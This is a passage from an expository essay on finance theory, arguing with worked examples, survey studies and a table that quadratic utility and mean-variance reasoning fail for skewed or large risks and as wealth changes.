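These reassuring figures come from diversified share and bond portfolios and do not apply to lotteries whose payoffs are skewed by design. Even if a share's return is exactly normal with a mean of zero, the payoff of a call option to buy it at today's price has a skewness of 1.6, because the option pays nothing if the share falls.

A loan's return is skewed in the other direction. With a 2 percent chance of default and a fixed loss on default, its skewness is about −6.9. Pooling 100 independent loans reduces this to −0.7, but defaults are rarely independent. If the default rate is 1 percent in nine years out of ten and 11 percent in the tenth, the average is still 2 percent, but even a very large pool has a skewness of about −2.7.

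The mean-variance approximation can fail badly for a single large risk. Suppose a person with relative risk aversion of 3 has wealth of 100, including a house worth 80 that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down. The expected loss is 0.08. If they maximized expected utility, they would pay up to 1.18 for full insurance. If they instead maximized the mean minus 3/200 of the variance, which matches their attitude to small risks, they would pay only up to 0.18. They would then turn down full insurance at 0.30, even though it is worth much more than that to them.

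One-off business decisions are often more like the house than the share portfolio. A small firm that stakes most of its capital on one product faces a few widely separated outcomes, with no later rounds to average them out.

### Risk aversion and wealth

The exact justification from quadratic utility requires that people put less money into risky assets as they grow richer, but the evidence suggests that they put in more. Lewis quotes the conclusion of Irwin Friend and Marshall Blume (1975) that constant *relative* risk aversion is "a fairly accurate description of the marketplace". If so, absolute risk aversion falls in inverse proportion to wealth.

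Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella (2008) used a survey that asked Italian households the most they would pay for a hypothetical risky security. Households with 10 percent more resources had about 7 percent lower absolute risk aversion, an elasticity of about 0.7. A comparison between households cannot show whether wealth reduces risk aversion or less risk-averse people are more likely to become wealthy. Pierre-André Chiappori and Paiella (2011) therefore followed the same households over time. They found that the share of financial wealth in risky assets hardly responded to changes in wealth, which suggests constant relative risk aversion.

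The two Italian studies disagree slightly, but the difference is small compared with their distance from quadratic utility. Consider an investor whose relative risk aversion is 3 at a wealth of 100, and whose wealth then rises to 120. If the safe return is zero and the risks are small, the amount held in a given risky asset changes as follows:

| Assumption about absolute risk aversion | Change in the amount held |
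|---|---|
| Quadratic utility, a = 133 | −60% |
| Constant (exponential utility) | None |
| Falls with an elasticity of 0.7 | +14% |
| Falls in proportion to wealth | +20% |

This error is large enough to change advice about saving over a lifetime or about how rich and poor clients should invest. It matters much less within a single month, because wealth changes little and a quadratic refitted to current wealth is accurate enough.

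Laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people chose more cautiously when the experimenters multiplied the real payoffs by 20 or more. This result concerns larger stakes at a given level of wealth, not how risk aversion changes as wealth rises. Any smooth, concave utility function of wealth is nearly straight over a few dollars and more curved over a few hundred, so greater caution at higher stakes does not favour quadratic utility.

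### The taste for skewness

Investors with quadratic utility are also indifferent to skewness. The household evidence that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth counts against this, because expected utility maximisers with such preferences must like positive skewness.

Share prices offer a more direct test of whether investors like skewness. If they do, they should bid up the shares that offer it and earn lower returns on them afterwards. Swedroe, in *Keep Skewness In Perspective*, summarises research that found that when idiosyncratic volatility (price movement specific to one company) increased, high-skewness shares earned less and low-skewness shares earned more, especially among small companies. Small, volatile shares are costly to trade and sell short, so some of this pattern may reflect overpricing that nobody can profitably correct.

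Neuberger and Payne find that option prices imply much more negative skewness than the market actually has. This gap seems to show a strong dislike of crashes, but ordinary risk aversion also produces such a gap, because insurance against bad outcomes is worth more than their probabilities alone suggest. When Lewis reweights monthly returns since 1926 by the marginal utility of an investor with constant relative risk aversion of 2.28, their skewness moves from −0.50 to −1.29. Quadratic utility would also give extra weight to losses, so the gap alone does not refute it.

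Lottery ticket purchases also do not distinguish quadratic utility from other risk-averse utility functions. A ticket that costs 2 and pays 1 on average has a lower mean and a higher variance than keeping the money, so no risk-averse expected utility maximiser would buy it. Buying such a ticket for the chance of a large prize contradicts the assumption of concave utility, which the justification from normal returns also requires.

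The taste for skewness matters more when the risk is larger. It has almost no effect for the monthly portfolios in Whelan's data, but it is decisive for the mirror-image lotteries from the first section, which every quadratic investor values equally. An investor with constant relative risk aversion of 3 values the lottery that pays 132 with probability 0.2 and 52 otherwise at about 57, and the one that pays 4 with probability 0.2 and 84 otherwise at about 9.
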